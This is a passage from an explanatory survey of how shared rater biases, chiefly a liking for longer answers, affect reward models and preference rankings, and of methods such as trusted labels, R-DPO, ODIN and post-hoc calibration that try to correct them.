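The shift moves every reviewer one unit to the left and adds each note's leaning to its quality. All six ratings stay the same, but B is now the better note. The ratings show how far apart the reviewers are but not which of them is neutral, and the ranking of the notes depends on which reviewer is treated as neutral. Gamba and colleagues prove that for any two notes with different leanings, some choice of neutral point reverses their order without changing any rating. No method that uses only the ratings can rule out that choice.

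Community Notes still has to produce one ranking, and a penalty on large estimates determines which one, as the prior does in the length model. If quality and leaning are uncorrelated, the penalty places the neutral point between true neutrality and the average reviewer. The ranking is then reliably right only if the average reviewer is neutral. In simulations with an average ideology of 2, the fitted neutral point was between 0.72 and 0.78, close to the predicted 0.80. A heavier penalty on ideology moves the neutral point towards the average reviewer, and a heavier penalty on quality moves it back. An engineer who adjusts these penalties to improve the fit may therefore also change whose view counts as neutral.

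Gamba and colleagues did not test this on real Community Notes data, and the working system has filters that their model leaves out. They suggest outside information that could help, such as expert ratings of some notes, which would fix the neutral point at the experts' view. The system could also require approval from both sides, or use direct signs of quality such as whether a note cites sources.

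### Trusted labels

The most direct way to correct a bias such as liking length is to collect judgements that are free of it. Suppose trusted raters compare the long and short answers from the first example and choose the short one 62% of the time. The short answer is then better by 0.5, and since ordinary raters favour the long one by 0.5, their bias must be 1.0. Xu and colleagues used labels in this way on LLMBar, a set of answer pairs for which people have established the correct choice. In some pairs, the worse answer looks more impressive. On one group of these, a correction learned from the correct choices raised the AI judge GPT-4o-mini's agreement with people from 58% to 86%. On ordinary pairs, where length was a fair sign of quality, agreement barely changed, from 94% to 93%.

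A modeller can use a smaller set of trusted labels to decide whether to apply the correction. The modeller ranks the answers with and without it, and applies it only if the corrected ranking agrees with the labels at least as well as the uncorrected one. Xu and colleagues tested this check on 60 pools with five AI judges, drawing 100 different sets of labels for each pool. With five labels per set, the check wrongly allowed the correction in 2 of 6,000 decisions. With ten or more, it made no such mistake, but because the test covered only 60 pools, the true share of pools at risk could still be as high as 6%.

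The gate prevents harm more reliably than it secures the correction's benefit. Where the correction would have helped, the gate switched it on 22% of the time with five labels and 59% with 40. The ranking then found 76% of the best answers on average, compared with 85% if the correction had always been on.

Forty labels from a strong AI judge cost about $0.14, ten times as much as the inexpensive judge's own comparisons for one pool. Reused across 100 similar pools, they add only about 10% to the cost. This saving depends on length meaning the same thing in all those pools, and the labels are useful only if the strong judge does not share the bias.

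Ordinary quality checks don't necessarily provide such labels. Companies often mix golden questions, which have known answers, into raters' work. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that to detect lack of effort, golden questions should have very certain answers and look like normal tasks. In one of their models, low effort shrinks all log-odds towards zero, so a rater making half the usual effort would choose the long answer 56% of the time instead of 62%. A shared bias instead pushes choices in one direction, and a careful rater who has that bias can still answer the golden questions correctly. The team also used a reward model to construct its questions, which could introduce the bias into the answer key.

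Asking more raters of the same kind may not help either. Suppose reviewers approve a correct label 73% of the time and a wrong one 27% of the time, but a shared bias adds 2 to the log-odds of approving a particular wrong label. They will then approve that label 73% of the time too, so no number of approvals can distinguish it from a correct one. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) show in *JABER* that a quality-control system that treats such approvals as independent evidence can assign a wrong label a probability close to 1. Their own system considers both possible explanations for the approvals, a correct label or a shared bias, and can request a new label instead of another review. This helps if accuracy is stronger relative to bias in new labels than in reviews, but the system needs the strength of each bias as an input.

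Cai and colleagues combine a small number of human comparisons with many AI judgements so that fewer human comparisons are needed. They first remove position bias from the AI judges' scores, then assume that human preferences are some mixture of the patterns in those scores. With 30 answers, fitting human votes alone requires estimating 29 numbers. If human preferences match the AI judges' consensus in everything but strength, only one number needs estimating, and the error from having few votes falls by a factor of 29. If the assumption is wrong, it introduces an error that more human votes do not remove, so the method gives the AI judgements less weight when they predict human choices badly. The method estimates what people prefer on the whole, including any bias they share.

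### The same content in two styles

A modeller who controls how answers look can get the missing information from ordinary votes. The modeller writes the same content in two styles and gives both versions a single quality score in the model. When a rater compares the two versions, quality cancels and the log-odds, adjusted for position, give the bias directly. The model can no longer trade quality for bias, because adding δ × length to quality would give the two versions different scores.

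To try this, Xu and colleagues took sets of factual statements and wrote a terse version of each and an elaborate one, padded with the same kind of empty clauses as before. Four AI judges compared all the versions. The team then analysed the same verdicts twice, once with a separate quality score for every version and once with a shared score for each pair. They again measured how much the log-probability of the verdicts varied across a range of coefficients:

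| Number of contents | 8 | 15 | 25 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| Shared scores | 10.8 | 30.8 | 75.3 | 172.7 |

A log-likelihood difference of 10.8 already means that the best coefficient makes the verdicts about 49,000 times as probable as the worst one in the range. With shared scores, more data help, and a modeller can estimate the coefficient without a prior. A prior can still distort the estimate. With 40 contents, a weak prior on quality moved it by 0.09 on average and a strong one by 0.66, but this distortion shrinks as the number of comparisons grows.

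Both analyses used the same votes, so the extra information comes from the claim that the two versions are equally good. This claim is easy to defend when the added clauses add no content, but harder for the legal memos in the previous section, where a longer version might contain better analysis.

The result also depends on how the writer lengthens the text. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini preferred the elaborate version in every pair with equal content but penalized obvious filler. A coefficient estimated from one kind of lengthening may therefore be wrong for another, and for ordinary answers, which mix both.

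### Changing what a person experiences

Feedback from actions has a similar problem, because someone with a distorted view of the world can behave the same way as someone who sees a different world accurately. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies simulated people who choose repeatedly between options with unknown chances of success. After each try, they update their beliefs and usually choose an option that seems good. An observer sees the choices but not the outcomes.

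The simplest bias in Biechy and colleagues' model is static, meaning it does not depend on what the person already believes. Suppose someone registers 75% of successes as successes, but also mistakes 15% of failures for successes. Four options that really succeed 20%, 50%, 60% and 35% of the time will then seem to succeed 27%, 45%, 51% and 36% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that an unbiased person whose options really had those apparent rates would make the same choices with the same probabilities. Statistical classifiers trained on thousands of simulated histories distinguished the two people correctly 50% of the time, no better than chance. The proof also covers a person who mistakes most failures for successes and most successes for failures. That person comes to favour the worst option, but an observer could read the same choices as those of an unbiased person whose options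 had different success rates.

The team also models confirmation bias, where a person is more likely to see a failure as a success if they already trust the option. Here an observer can learn more by making a trusted option fail several times in a row. An unbiased person loses trust in the option and switches, while a biased person discounts the failures and stays. In simulations, the two kinds of behaviour became almost completely distinct after 16 rounds when the observer could also force the person to keep trying the option. It took 27 rounds when the person chose freely, but unbiased people then suffered about 10 forced failures on average instead of 16. Both round counts are far below the 260 that the team's theorem guarantees to be enough.

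However, the simulated bias was extreme. With the team's settings, the biased person initially notices fewer than one in 3,000 of the forced failures. The test also worked for considerably weaker biases, but once the bias was weak enough, the two kinds of behaviour became too similar to separate within 600 rounds.

Forced failures may achieve nothing against static biases. If a person sometimes misses a success but always recognises a failure, a forced failure looks the same to them as to an unbiased person, so the two remain indistinguishable. If the person sometimes mistakes failures for successes, a forced failure provides some information, but Biechy and colleagues have not worked out how much. They also leave open whether choices alone could reveal confirmation bias. A steady liking for long answers is closer to a static bias because it doesn't depend on what the rater has come to believe.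 Paired long and short versions of the same content therefore look more promising than forced failures for identifying it.

None of this is ready for use with real people. Biechy and colleagues point out that 16 failures in a row would frustrate users and drive some of them away, and that someone who stays with an option may be right about it. They say fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited, and they recommend studies with informed consent, low stakes and genuine evidence against the person's belief.

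## Deciding which tendencies count as bias, and who decides

A modeller cannot use votes alone to tell quality from a bias that raters share, and so needs some other reason to call a tendency a bias before subtracting it. At least five standards could provide that reason, and the same tendency can count as a bias under one but not another.

| Standard | When a liking for long answers counts as a bias |
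|---|---|
| Raters' own priorities | Raters would not want length to matter if they thought about it |
| Expert judgement | Experts do not find the longer answers better |
| Rating instructions | The instructions tell raters not to reward length |
| Invariance | Raters still prefer the longer of two equally correct answers |
| Consent of those affected | People who will have to live with the model's answers would object |

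Papers that propose a correction often assume that the tendency they correct is a bias. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, attribute raters' liking for length to imperfect rating criteria and uneven annotator quality. They then train a reward model whose scores depend on length as little as possible. Raters had chosen the longer answer in 58% of the test pairs, and on those pairs the new model agreed with them less often than an ordinary reward model did. It agreed more often on the other pairs and slightly less often overall. Zhao and colleagues treat the lower agreement on the first group as a success, because a model that ranked answers by length alone would agree with raters on every pair in that group. But agreement would also fall if many of the longer answers had won because they were better, so the result supports the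 correction only if one already accepts that the liking for length is a bias.

### Detail and padding

The main argument against that assumption is that people want detail. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, express it as a formula for the quality a judge sees in an answer:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability covers qualities that do not depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and the absence of abuse. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which the team measures by conditional entropy, roughly how much of the text a reader could not have predicted from the question.

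Tests of the formula varied one part while trying to hold the other steady. GPT-4 compared the results with its own ordinary answers to 805 instructions. Pasting the same answer three times made it longer without adding information, and the tripled version won less than half of the comparisons. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost. But asking for comprehensive coverage raised the win rate, and asking for brevity lowered it. With a prompt that asked for detail, relevance and logic, GPT-4 beat its ordinary answers 70% of the time.

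If people judge the same way, they don't value length itself, and a modeller who subtracts a length term will penalise informative answers. But this evidence comes mainly from GPT-4, and people may differ. In one case from Hu and colleagues, GPT-4 preferred a long discussion of whether a tweet was offensive, while people preferred a much shorter one. The human raters in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, discussed earlier, also disliked longer versions of the same content.

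The formula defines quality as whatever the judge prefers, so it leaves open whether those preferences are biased. More information is not always better, for example when someone wants a yes or a no. The team found that length affects the judge's preferences through the amount of information in an answer, but still wanted an evaluation that length does not confound. They therefore built AdapAlpaca, a test that compares each answer with a reference answer of similar length. This design involves a further choice about what to reward, because an answer can win by fitting more information into the same space but gets no credit for covering more ground at greater length. There may be good reasons for a leaderboard to reward concision in this way, but they do not come from the experiments.

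### What raters say they want

If the reward is meant to capture what raters value, their own priorities are the obvious standard for deciding which tendencies count as bias. When a rater says that length should not matter but then favors longer responses, the modeller has a reason to correct the vote.

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested how well such statements match behaviour. They used PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023, in which 1,396 people in 35 countries first stated how important various qualities of an AI's answers were to them. The participants then scored 29,347 answers from 21 models on a scale from 1 to 100. The researchers compared answers to the same prompt and adjusted for which model wrote them. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a score 5.56 points higher, the strongest association of any feature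 they measured. The same increase in relevance to the prompt was associated with 3.69 more points, and in lists and headings with 1.93.

The survey had no question about length, so a preference for longer answers could mean that people reward something they do not claim to value. They may instead have used length as a cue for something they do value, since they perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, a quality to which they had given an average importance of 89 out of 100. Finding out whether the longer answers really had that quality requires examining the answers themselves, not surveying people's priorities.

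How well people's stated priorities matched their ratings also depended on the measure. For each quality, the researchers designed a measurable text feature, such as the density of numbers and names for "factual and informative". People who gave a quality higher priority did not, on average, give detectably more weight to the matching feature. But they did give higher ratings to models that other participants perceived as strong on that quality. A weak match between stated priorities and ratings may therefore mean that the researcher chose a poor measure, rather than that raters fail to follow their own values.

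Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. Their relative priorities among the surveyed qualities did not predict this weight. At least 24% of participants asked for more length or detail at some point and at least 7% asked for less, though the software that coded the comments missed roughly four in five requests. This supports the view that many people want detail, but the median answer had only 57 words. Someone who wants more than 57 words may still find 800 too many, so even a sincere request for detail does not show that a general liking for length is free of bias.

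### What experts prefer

Experts can notice errors that other raters miss, so their judgement is an attractive standard where mistakes are serious. But their votes can differ from their judgement of quality. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, analysed 26,804 votes by more than 700 clinicians on answers to medical questions. The clinicians also rated answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy. For about 5,000 of the comparisons, the researchers could check a clinician's vote against the same clinician's ratings. The table rearranges their results to show ties separately.

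| Criterion | Chosen answer rated better | Rated equal | Chosen answer rated worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |

When clinicians in Elhassan and colleagues' study rated two answers differently on harmlessness, they chose the less harmful one 93% of the time. Elhassan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety, stressing that the chosen answer was no more harmless than the rejected one in 46% of votes. In most of those votes, the two answers were tied on harmlessness, and choosing the clearer of two equally safe answers is not a mistake. The 93% figure may still be too high, since a clinician who likes an answer may rate it higher on everything.

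The team also compared how well two groups of features predict the votes, using a measure of fit that is 0 for a useless model and approaches 1 for a perfect one. Accuracy and harmlessness scored 0.551, while length, clarity and completeness, which the team calls surface features, scored 0.588. All the features together reached only 0.731, so the groups must overlap heavily, and accuracy and harmlessness predict most of what the surface features predict. Calling a feature "surface" is also a decision about what counts as bias. Many clinicians would not call completeness superficial, because an answer that leaves out a warning sign can harm a patient.

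As a remedy, the researchers reversed every vote in which the clinician had rated the rejected answer higher on harmlessness or accuracy, and then recalculated the ranking. This means the clinician's ratings on those criteria override their vote. The case for that is good in medicine, but it would be weaker for a poem or a cover letter, where nobody has a comparable list of safety criteria. Experts can also share the disputed tendency. The lawyers described earlier no longer favoured the excellent memo once it was the shorter of the two.

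### Instructions and invariance

Written rating instructions avoid some of these problems because people can read them before anyone votes. Raters have agreed to follow them as part of the job, so a systematic departure is an error. For InstructGPT, for example, Ouyang and colleagues told labellers that helpful answers are not overly long or rambling. A labeller who rewarded rambling answers was breaking that rule, even if they enjoyed reading them.

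Developers can only write instructions about what they have thought of, and a phrase like "overly long" leaves the labeller to decide how long is too long. Developers may also change their minds. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to prioritise helpfulness when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. A labeller who followed the earlier priorities could look biased when judged by the later ones. If the criteria were at fault, as Zhao and colleagues suggest, raters who rewarded length may have been doing what the developer asked.

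The invariance standard doesn't require raters or developers to have an opinion about length. An experimenter changes one feature while holding correctness fixed, and any remaining preference cannot be a preference for correctness. The standard works well when the feature is unrelated to the content. Explanations are harder to test because two equally correct ones can still differ in clarity or thoroughness, and readers may reasonably care about both. If the experimenter holds these fixed too, the remaining preference for length will usually look smaller. The measured size of the bias therefore depends on which qualities the experimenter chooses to hold fixed.

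### Names that signal gender or ethnicity

A signature is one of the easier features to classify as bias. Two answers that differ only in the name at the end have the same content, so a preference between them must come from the name. Ferrara and colleagues treat names and length the same way mathematically, as declared attributes with a bias coefficient, but the reasons for correcting them differ.

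Suppose that every rater, after careful thought, still wanted answers signed with names that signal one ethnic group. Their votes would match their stated priorities, but most people would object to a model that learned this preference. The objection concerns people other than the raters, including those whom the model would treat as less welcome. This is the best case for making the consent of those affected a separate standard, because a few dozen raters can shape a system that millions of people use. The main difficulty is that nobody can ask everyone affected, and they may disagree. With names, a developer can fall back on a widely shared norm against discrimination, but there is no such norm for the length of an answer.

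The difference also matters when a developer decides how much to correct. A developer can't tell from the votes how much of the raters' shared tendency belongs in the reward, and training amplifies whatever part is left there. Ferrara and colleagues describe two ways to set the amount. A developer can keep the attribute as frequent as it was in the reference policy, or choose a target, such as an equal share for two groups of names.

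Equal shares make sense as a goal for names, but it is hard to say why half of all answers should be long. Keeping the reference policy's rate avoids picking a number, but assumes that the reference policy's answers were already about the right length. Ferrara and colleagues call both the choice between these options and the choice of attribute normative.

### The dispute over purified preferences

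Economists have argued about a similar problem since experiments showed that people's choices depend on seemingly irrelevant circumstances. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who were given the mug and could then sell it valued it at $7.12. Being given a mug seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, but the data do not show which price is wrong.

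Many behavioural economists try to reconstruct what people would choose if they reasoned without error. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification, a phrase they take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. The target reward in a bias model is a purified preference in this sense.

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) offers a more cautious method that does not rely on hidden true preferences. Roughly, it ranks one option above another only if the person never chooses the lower-ranked option when both are available. If choices conflict, the pair may have no ranking. To apply this rule, an analyst must distinguish the options from "ancillary conditions", features of the situation that may affect a choice but should not affect the evaluation.

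They suggest distinguishing an option's features from ancillary conditions by imagining that somebody else makes the choice on the person's behalf. A red car is still red if another person picks it, so colour belongs to the option. The time at which the person chooses does not carry over to the other person's choice, so it can count as an ancillary condition.

In reward learning, the rater's choice really is delegated to the reward model. An answer has no left or right position when a user receives only one, so the test supports correcting for position. But the user still has to read a long answer, so length is part of the option. The name in a signature is also part of the option, because the user sees it. The test therefore cannot explain what is wrong with a preference for one ethnic group. To explain that, a developer has to consider the interests of other people.

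Bernheim and Rangel also allow analysts to discard choices made under suspect conditions, where evidence suggests that the person misunderstood the options. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know that traffic comes from the right. This doesn't show that they want to be hit by a car. Bernheim and Rangel define a mistake as a choice made under suspect conditions that contradicts the person's choices under better conditions.

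Under this definition, a preference for long answers is a mistake if raters reward them when skimming but not when they have time to read and check them. A modeller could test this by collecting votes under both conditions. If careful readers still prefer the long answers, the definition gives no reason to subtract the effect of length from the reward.

Bernheim and Rangel doubt that people can settle conflicts among their choices by choosing which ones should count. That decision is itself a choice made under particular conditions, so giving it priority needs a justification, and a further choice about choices would raise the same problem. The same doubt applies to asking raters whether they endorse their earlier votes.

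Infante and colleagues make a more basic objection to purification. They imagine a man, Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is more prominent in the cafeteria. Even if Joe had perfect information, intelligence, memory and self-control, the facts about the health benefits of fruit and the pleasure of cake might not determine which matters more at lunch. He could then follow the display without making any error of reasoning. Insisting that an error-free Joe must have one fixed preference assumes an inner rational agent trapped inside a layer of faulty psychology. Infante and colleagues find no evidence for such an agent, and their criticism also covers Bernheim and Rangel's approach of discarding suspect choices.

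They do accept some purification of preferences. When energy suppliers sell the same product under complicated tariffs, customers often fail to pick the cheapest. It is reasonable to call this a mistake because the tariffs can be ranked objectively by price, while cake and fruit have no objective ranking.

Hausman replied that one can attribute a preference for fruit to Joe without assuming an inner agent, if Joe generally cares about his health and regrets his sugar binges. He also suggested experiments that present the options without bias. Infante and colleagues answered in *'On the Econ within'* (2016) that regret also depends on context. Joe regrets the cake in front of a mirror, but in the cafeteria he might equally have regretted being unable to buy it. They added that it is unclear what an unbiased presentation would be. People sometimes choose one of two options but put a higher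 price on the other when they value each separately. Reward learning has a related problem when it uses both comparisons and numerical scores.

Later defenders of purification changed its account of rationality or questioned the alternative. *The Econ within or the Econ above* bases purification on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together rather than how the person reasoned, and argues that this removes the need for an inner agent. Bernheim (2021), in *In defense of behavioral welfare economics*, answers Sugden's criticisms and points to limits in Sugden's proposal to assess policies by people's opportunities instead of their purified preferences. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* traces the disagreement to competing axioms. Some approaches require that what is good for a person not vary with context, while others put the person's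 own choices first.

The tariff example is the most useful part of this dispute for reward learning. Voting for an answer with a false date is like choosing an expensive tariff, because a fact shows the choice to be wrong. Voting for a fuller explanation is closer to choosing between cake and fruit. A preference for longer answers can be of either kind. A rater who mistakes padding for information has made an error, but one who enjoys a leisurely explanation may not have.

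### Who makes the decision

In practice, whoever designs the correction or the leaderboard, or writes the rating guidelines, decides which tendencies count as bias. Zhao and colleagues treated length as a bias when they added a penalty to their training objective for rewards that can be predicted from it. Readers can see the penalty, but the paper justifies it in only a few sentences, and the raters had no say in the decision.

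Arena's operators were more open about their part in the choice. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, write that what counts as a confounder is "to some extent up to our interpretation". They published votes, style measurements and code so that others could try different features. They also say they looked for a correction because GPT-4o-mini ranked surprisingly high and Claude surprisingly low compared with anecdotal experience. A ranking that looks wrong is a fair reason to investigate, but if the corrected ranking looks right to the same people, that is weak evidence for the correction. The choice has become more influential since Arena made the adjusted ranking its default.

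The people who write rating guidelines decide what counts as bias earlier and less visibly than those who analyse the votes, because their choices have already influenced how raters vote. Ouyang and colleagues published excerpts from their instructions, so outsiders can tell that InstructGPT's labellers had a reason to mark down rambling. Without the instructions, a modeller cannot tell whether a rater is expressing a personal preference or following the developer's guidelines.

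Raters could have a larger role in deciding what counts as bias. Chen and colleagues recommend asking them directly about length and other observable properties, and testing their replies against later choices. Infante and colleagues discuss economists' methods that include a face-to-face interview in which people reconsider choices that conflict. A developer could do the same with a rater who praises brevity but chooses long answers. The rater might say that the long answers contained something important, which would be a reason not to correct for length, or might admit to having skimmed them. The interview is a new context that can influence the reply, so the reply is evidence but doesn't settle the question.

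Developers could also adopt Bernheim and Rangel's practice of labelling choices as provisionally suspect and reporting how the conclusions change when those choices are left in. For a reward model, they would publish results with and without each correction, so that people who disagree about whether a preference for longer answers is a bias can see how correcting for it changes the results. Users can settle part of that disagreement for themselves by asking for a shorter or longer answer. A preference about names is harder to leave to each user, because the people it disadvantages may not be in the conversation.

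## Subtracting the preference for length

A developer who decides that raters' liking for long answers is at least partly a bias can remove that bias while training the reward model, inside the DPO loss, from the scores of a finished reward model, or from the internal numbers the model uses to compute those scores. Raters' votes alone cannot separate this bias from true preference, so every method has to assume something about how length relates to quality. Most assume that longer answers are, on average, no better than shorter ones.

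### A correction by hand

The simplest correction is to fit a straight line that predicts score from length, then subtract the predicted score from each actual score. In an invented example, a reward model scores four answers to the same question. Each score is the target reward plus a bias of 0.3 per 100 words, but the developer sees only the lengths and scores.

| Answer | Words | Target reward | Score | Corrected score |
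|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise and correct | 100 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Partly wrong | 200 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Padded | 300 | 0.5 | 1.4 | −0.1 |
| Thorough | 400 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.7 |

1. Find the averages, which are 250 words and a score of 1.5.
2. For each answer, multiply its distance from the average length, in hundreds of words, by its distance from the average score. The products are 0.3, 0.45, −0.05 and 1.8, which add up to 2.5. Divide by the sum of the squared distances in length, which is 5. The slope is 0.5 points per 100 words.
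3. Subtract 0.5 from each score for every 100 words.

The padded answer originally scored slightly higher than the concise one, and the correction rightly reverses their order. But it also puts the concise answer above the thorough one, which had the highest target reward. The slope of 0.5 includes the 0.3 bias and another 0.2 that arises because the longer answers in this set are better on average. Subtracting the line removes both. The corrected scores have no correlation with length, so a developer who checked only that correlation would miss this error.

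### During reward model training

Early methods tried to stop the reward model from learning the preference in the first place. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, trained two reward models together as a product of experts, a technique that combines models by multiplying their outputs:

combined reward ∝ main expert's output × bias expert's output

On a logarithmic scale the product becomes a sum, so this is the additive bias model with a neural network as the bias term. Training fits the combined reward to the votes. The developer then discards the bias expert and trains the policy with the main expert.

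Shen and colleagues handicapped the bias expert to steer it toward learning about length, because nothing in the formula makes it do so. They gave it 560 million parameters, compared with 7 billion for the main expert, and a higher learning rate, because small models that learn fast tend to pick up simple patterns. They also added random noise to its input, which obscures the meaning of a text but not its length.

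The method therefore assumes that whatever a weak model can learn is bias. Shen and colleagues varied the size of the bias expert, and their results suggest that keeping it weak matters. With 560 million parameters, it agreed with raters 56.4% of the time. A rule that always picks the longer answer would do about as well, since raters chose the longer answer in 58% of the pairs that Zhao and colleagues took from the same collection of votes. With 7.1 billion parameters, the bias expert reached 66.7%, so it must have learned a good deal besides length. Discarding what it learned could discard knowledge of quality too.

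In one of the main experiments, the policy's answers were 15% shorter than with an ordinary reward model and won 57.5% of comparisons by human judges, counting a tie as half a win. The correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.18 to 0.14 in that experiment, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not eliminate the bias.

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) names length explicitly. Its reward model has two output layers, or heads, on top of the same language model. One produces a quality score and the other a length score. In simplified form, training minimises:

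loss = voting loss on (quality score + length score) + |correlation of quality score with length| − correlation of length score with length + overlap between the heads

The voting loss trains the two heads so that their scores together predict the raters' choices. The correlation terms push everything that varies with length into the length score, and the overlap term makes the two heads use different features of the text. The developer drops the length head before training the policy.

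On held-out votes from Open Assistant, a public collection of rated conversations, the rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while agreement with raters fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. The overall change in agreement was small because two larger changes partly offset each other. Agreement fell from 86.8% to 82.4% where raters had chosen the longer answer, and rose from 39.3% to 45.4%, still below chance, where they had chosen the shorter one. A reward can thus have almost no correlation with length and still agree with raters much more often when they prefer the longer answer.

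Human judges may also favour length, so ODIN compared policies whose answers had similar average lengths. Eight students judged the answers and preferred the ODIN-trained policies in each of these comparisons.

### Inside the DPO loss

DPO has no separate reward model to correct. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, therefore put a length term into the loss itself and called the result R-DPO. They subtract α points of reward for every token in the usual RLHF objective and then follow the same steps that lead to ordinary DPO, which gives:

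log-odds that A is preferred to B = β × (log-ratio of A − log-ratio of B) + α × (length of A − length of B)

An answer's log-ratio is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy. The formula is the additive bias model again, with α as the bias coefficient per token. The length term accounts for part of each vote, so the policy only has to account for the rest.

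With α = 0.01, a value Park and colleagues used for dialogue, the length term adds 1.0 to the log-odds for a pair in which raters chose an answer 100 tokens longer than the other. At the start of training, when all log-ratios are zero, ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. R-DPO gives this pair a weight of 0.27, and would give it 0.73 if the chosen answer had been 100 tokens shorter. The policy therefore learns more from votes for shorter answers than from votes for longer ones.

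Park and colleagues chose α by hand because it cannot be determined from the votes. They also used the same α for all raters, although some may care about length much more than others.

In their experiments, DPO amplified a small difference in length. Chosen answers in the dialogue data averaged 80 tokens and rejected ones 76, yet ordinary DPO produced answers about twice as long. A stronger penalty for departing from the reference policy also shortens answers, but it limits improvements in quality. The team compared R-DPO with ordinary DPO runs in which a stronger penalty had produced the same average length. With GPT-4 as judge, R-DPO's win rate was close to 20% higher for dialogue and 15% higher for summaries.

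The correction was much less complete on new answers than on the training data. Park and colleagues computed the reward implied by each trained policy. For answers in the training data, this reward had little or no positive correlation with length, and with a large α the correlation was negative. For answers the policies wrote themselves, length explained 30–46% of the variation in reward, even when training included the length term. The policies had moved to lengths that were rare in the training data, where there was little data to constrain the reward.

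Besides raters, the training algorithm may also make answers longer. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) offers a proof that DPO's optimisation is sensitive to length. An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so a longer answer gives training more terms to change. The paper changes how the loss computes an answer's likelihood, which made answers 10–40% shorter and improved performance. Even a perfect model of the rater would not remove any lengthening that comes from the algorithm.

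### Correcting the scores of a finished reward model

A developer who already has a reward model can subtract a fixed amount per word, token or character from its scores. The amount is hard to choose because reward models use different scales. On a benchmark used in *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), correct answers outscored incorrect ones by an average of 10.7 points with one public reward model and 2.8 with another. A 1-point penalty is less than a tenth of the average gap for the first model but more than a third for the second.

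Huang and colleagues tried a penalty of 0.001 points per character on many reward models. When they used the models to rank chatbots, the penalty usually helped, but it made one ranking worse and had no effect on another. Their own method, post-hoc calibration, works out the amount from the scores:

1. Collect a set of answers with their lengths and scores.
2. For each length, fit a line to the scores of answers with similar lengths, giving more weight to the closest ones and less to outliers. The fitted value is the typical score at that length.
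3. Subtract the typical score from each answer's actual score.

The local lines join into a smooth curve, so the correction can be steep at some lengths and flat at others. A few hundred answers are enough to fit the curve. The correction needs no votes or retraining, and Huang and colleagues processed 300,000 scores in 30 seconds on one ordinary processor.

The method explicitly assumes that the average difference in target reward is zero across all pairs of answers with any two lengths, say 100 and 400 words. If the 400-word answers had a real advantage, it would go into the curve and disappear from the reward, as in the example with four answers.

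Huang and colleagues tested 33 reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is clearly better. Calibration reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.29 to 0.02, while the fixed penalty reduced it to 0.21. Adding calibration to a fixed penalty raised the benchmark score by 3.11 points on average, and the largest loss was about 1 point. The higher scores are good evidence that many of these models had scored answers wrongly because of length, since the benchmark's labels don't depend on the calibration.

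The team also used calibrated scores to choose training pairs for DPO. Win rate against a reference model rose by about 9.5 points with Llama 3 and 7 points with Gemma 2. These gains are harder to interpret because the win rate is itself statistically corrected for length, which tends to favor a method that removes the effect of length from the reward.

### Where a straight line fails

If we fit a straight line, we assume that 100 extra tokens add the same bias to a short answer as to a long one. Suppose instead that reward models penalise very short answers but are otherwise unaffected by length. Five equally good answers of 20, 120, 220, 320 and 420 tokens might then have biases of 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The best straight line rises by 0.2 per 100 tokens. Subtracting it removes only a fifth of the difference in bias between the two shortest answers, and it puts the longest answer 0.6 below the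 120-token answer, although both had the same bias.

Zhao and colleagues found a curve of roughly this shape. The scores of their ordinary reward model rose steeply and almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens. Beyond that they levelled off, and in some cases they fell slightly. In *Bias Fitting* they therefore let a small neural network learn the shape, in three stages:

1. Train an ordinary reward model and leave its length bias in place.
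2. Train the small network to predict the reward from the length alone.
3. Continue training the reward model on the votes, with an added penalty for any correlation between its scores and the network's predictions. Every eight steps, switch between training the reward model and training the network, so that the curve keeps up with the changing scores.

The table shows how often four versions of a reward model based on Qwen2.5-7B agreed with raters.

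| Reward model | All pairs | Raters chose the longer answer | Raters chose the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Fixed length penalty | 70.5% | 79.8% | 59.0% |
| ODIN | 70.1% | 78.6% | 59.5% |
| Bias fitting | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |

Bias fitting narrowed the gap between the two kinds of pair from 24 points to 8. The training results are better evidence that quality improved. With labels from the corrected reward model, DPO produced answers of 174 tokens on average instead of 254. GPT-4 preferred them to the starting model's answers 67.3% of the time, compared with 61.7% for answers from training with the ordinary reward model. The win rate isn't corrected for length, and GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, so the shorter answers probably were better.

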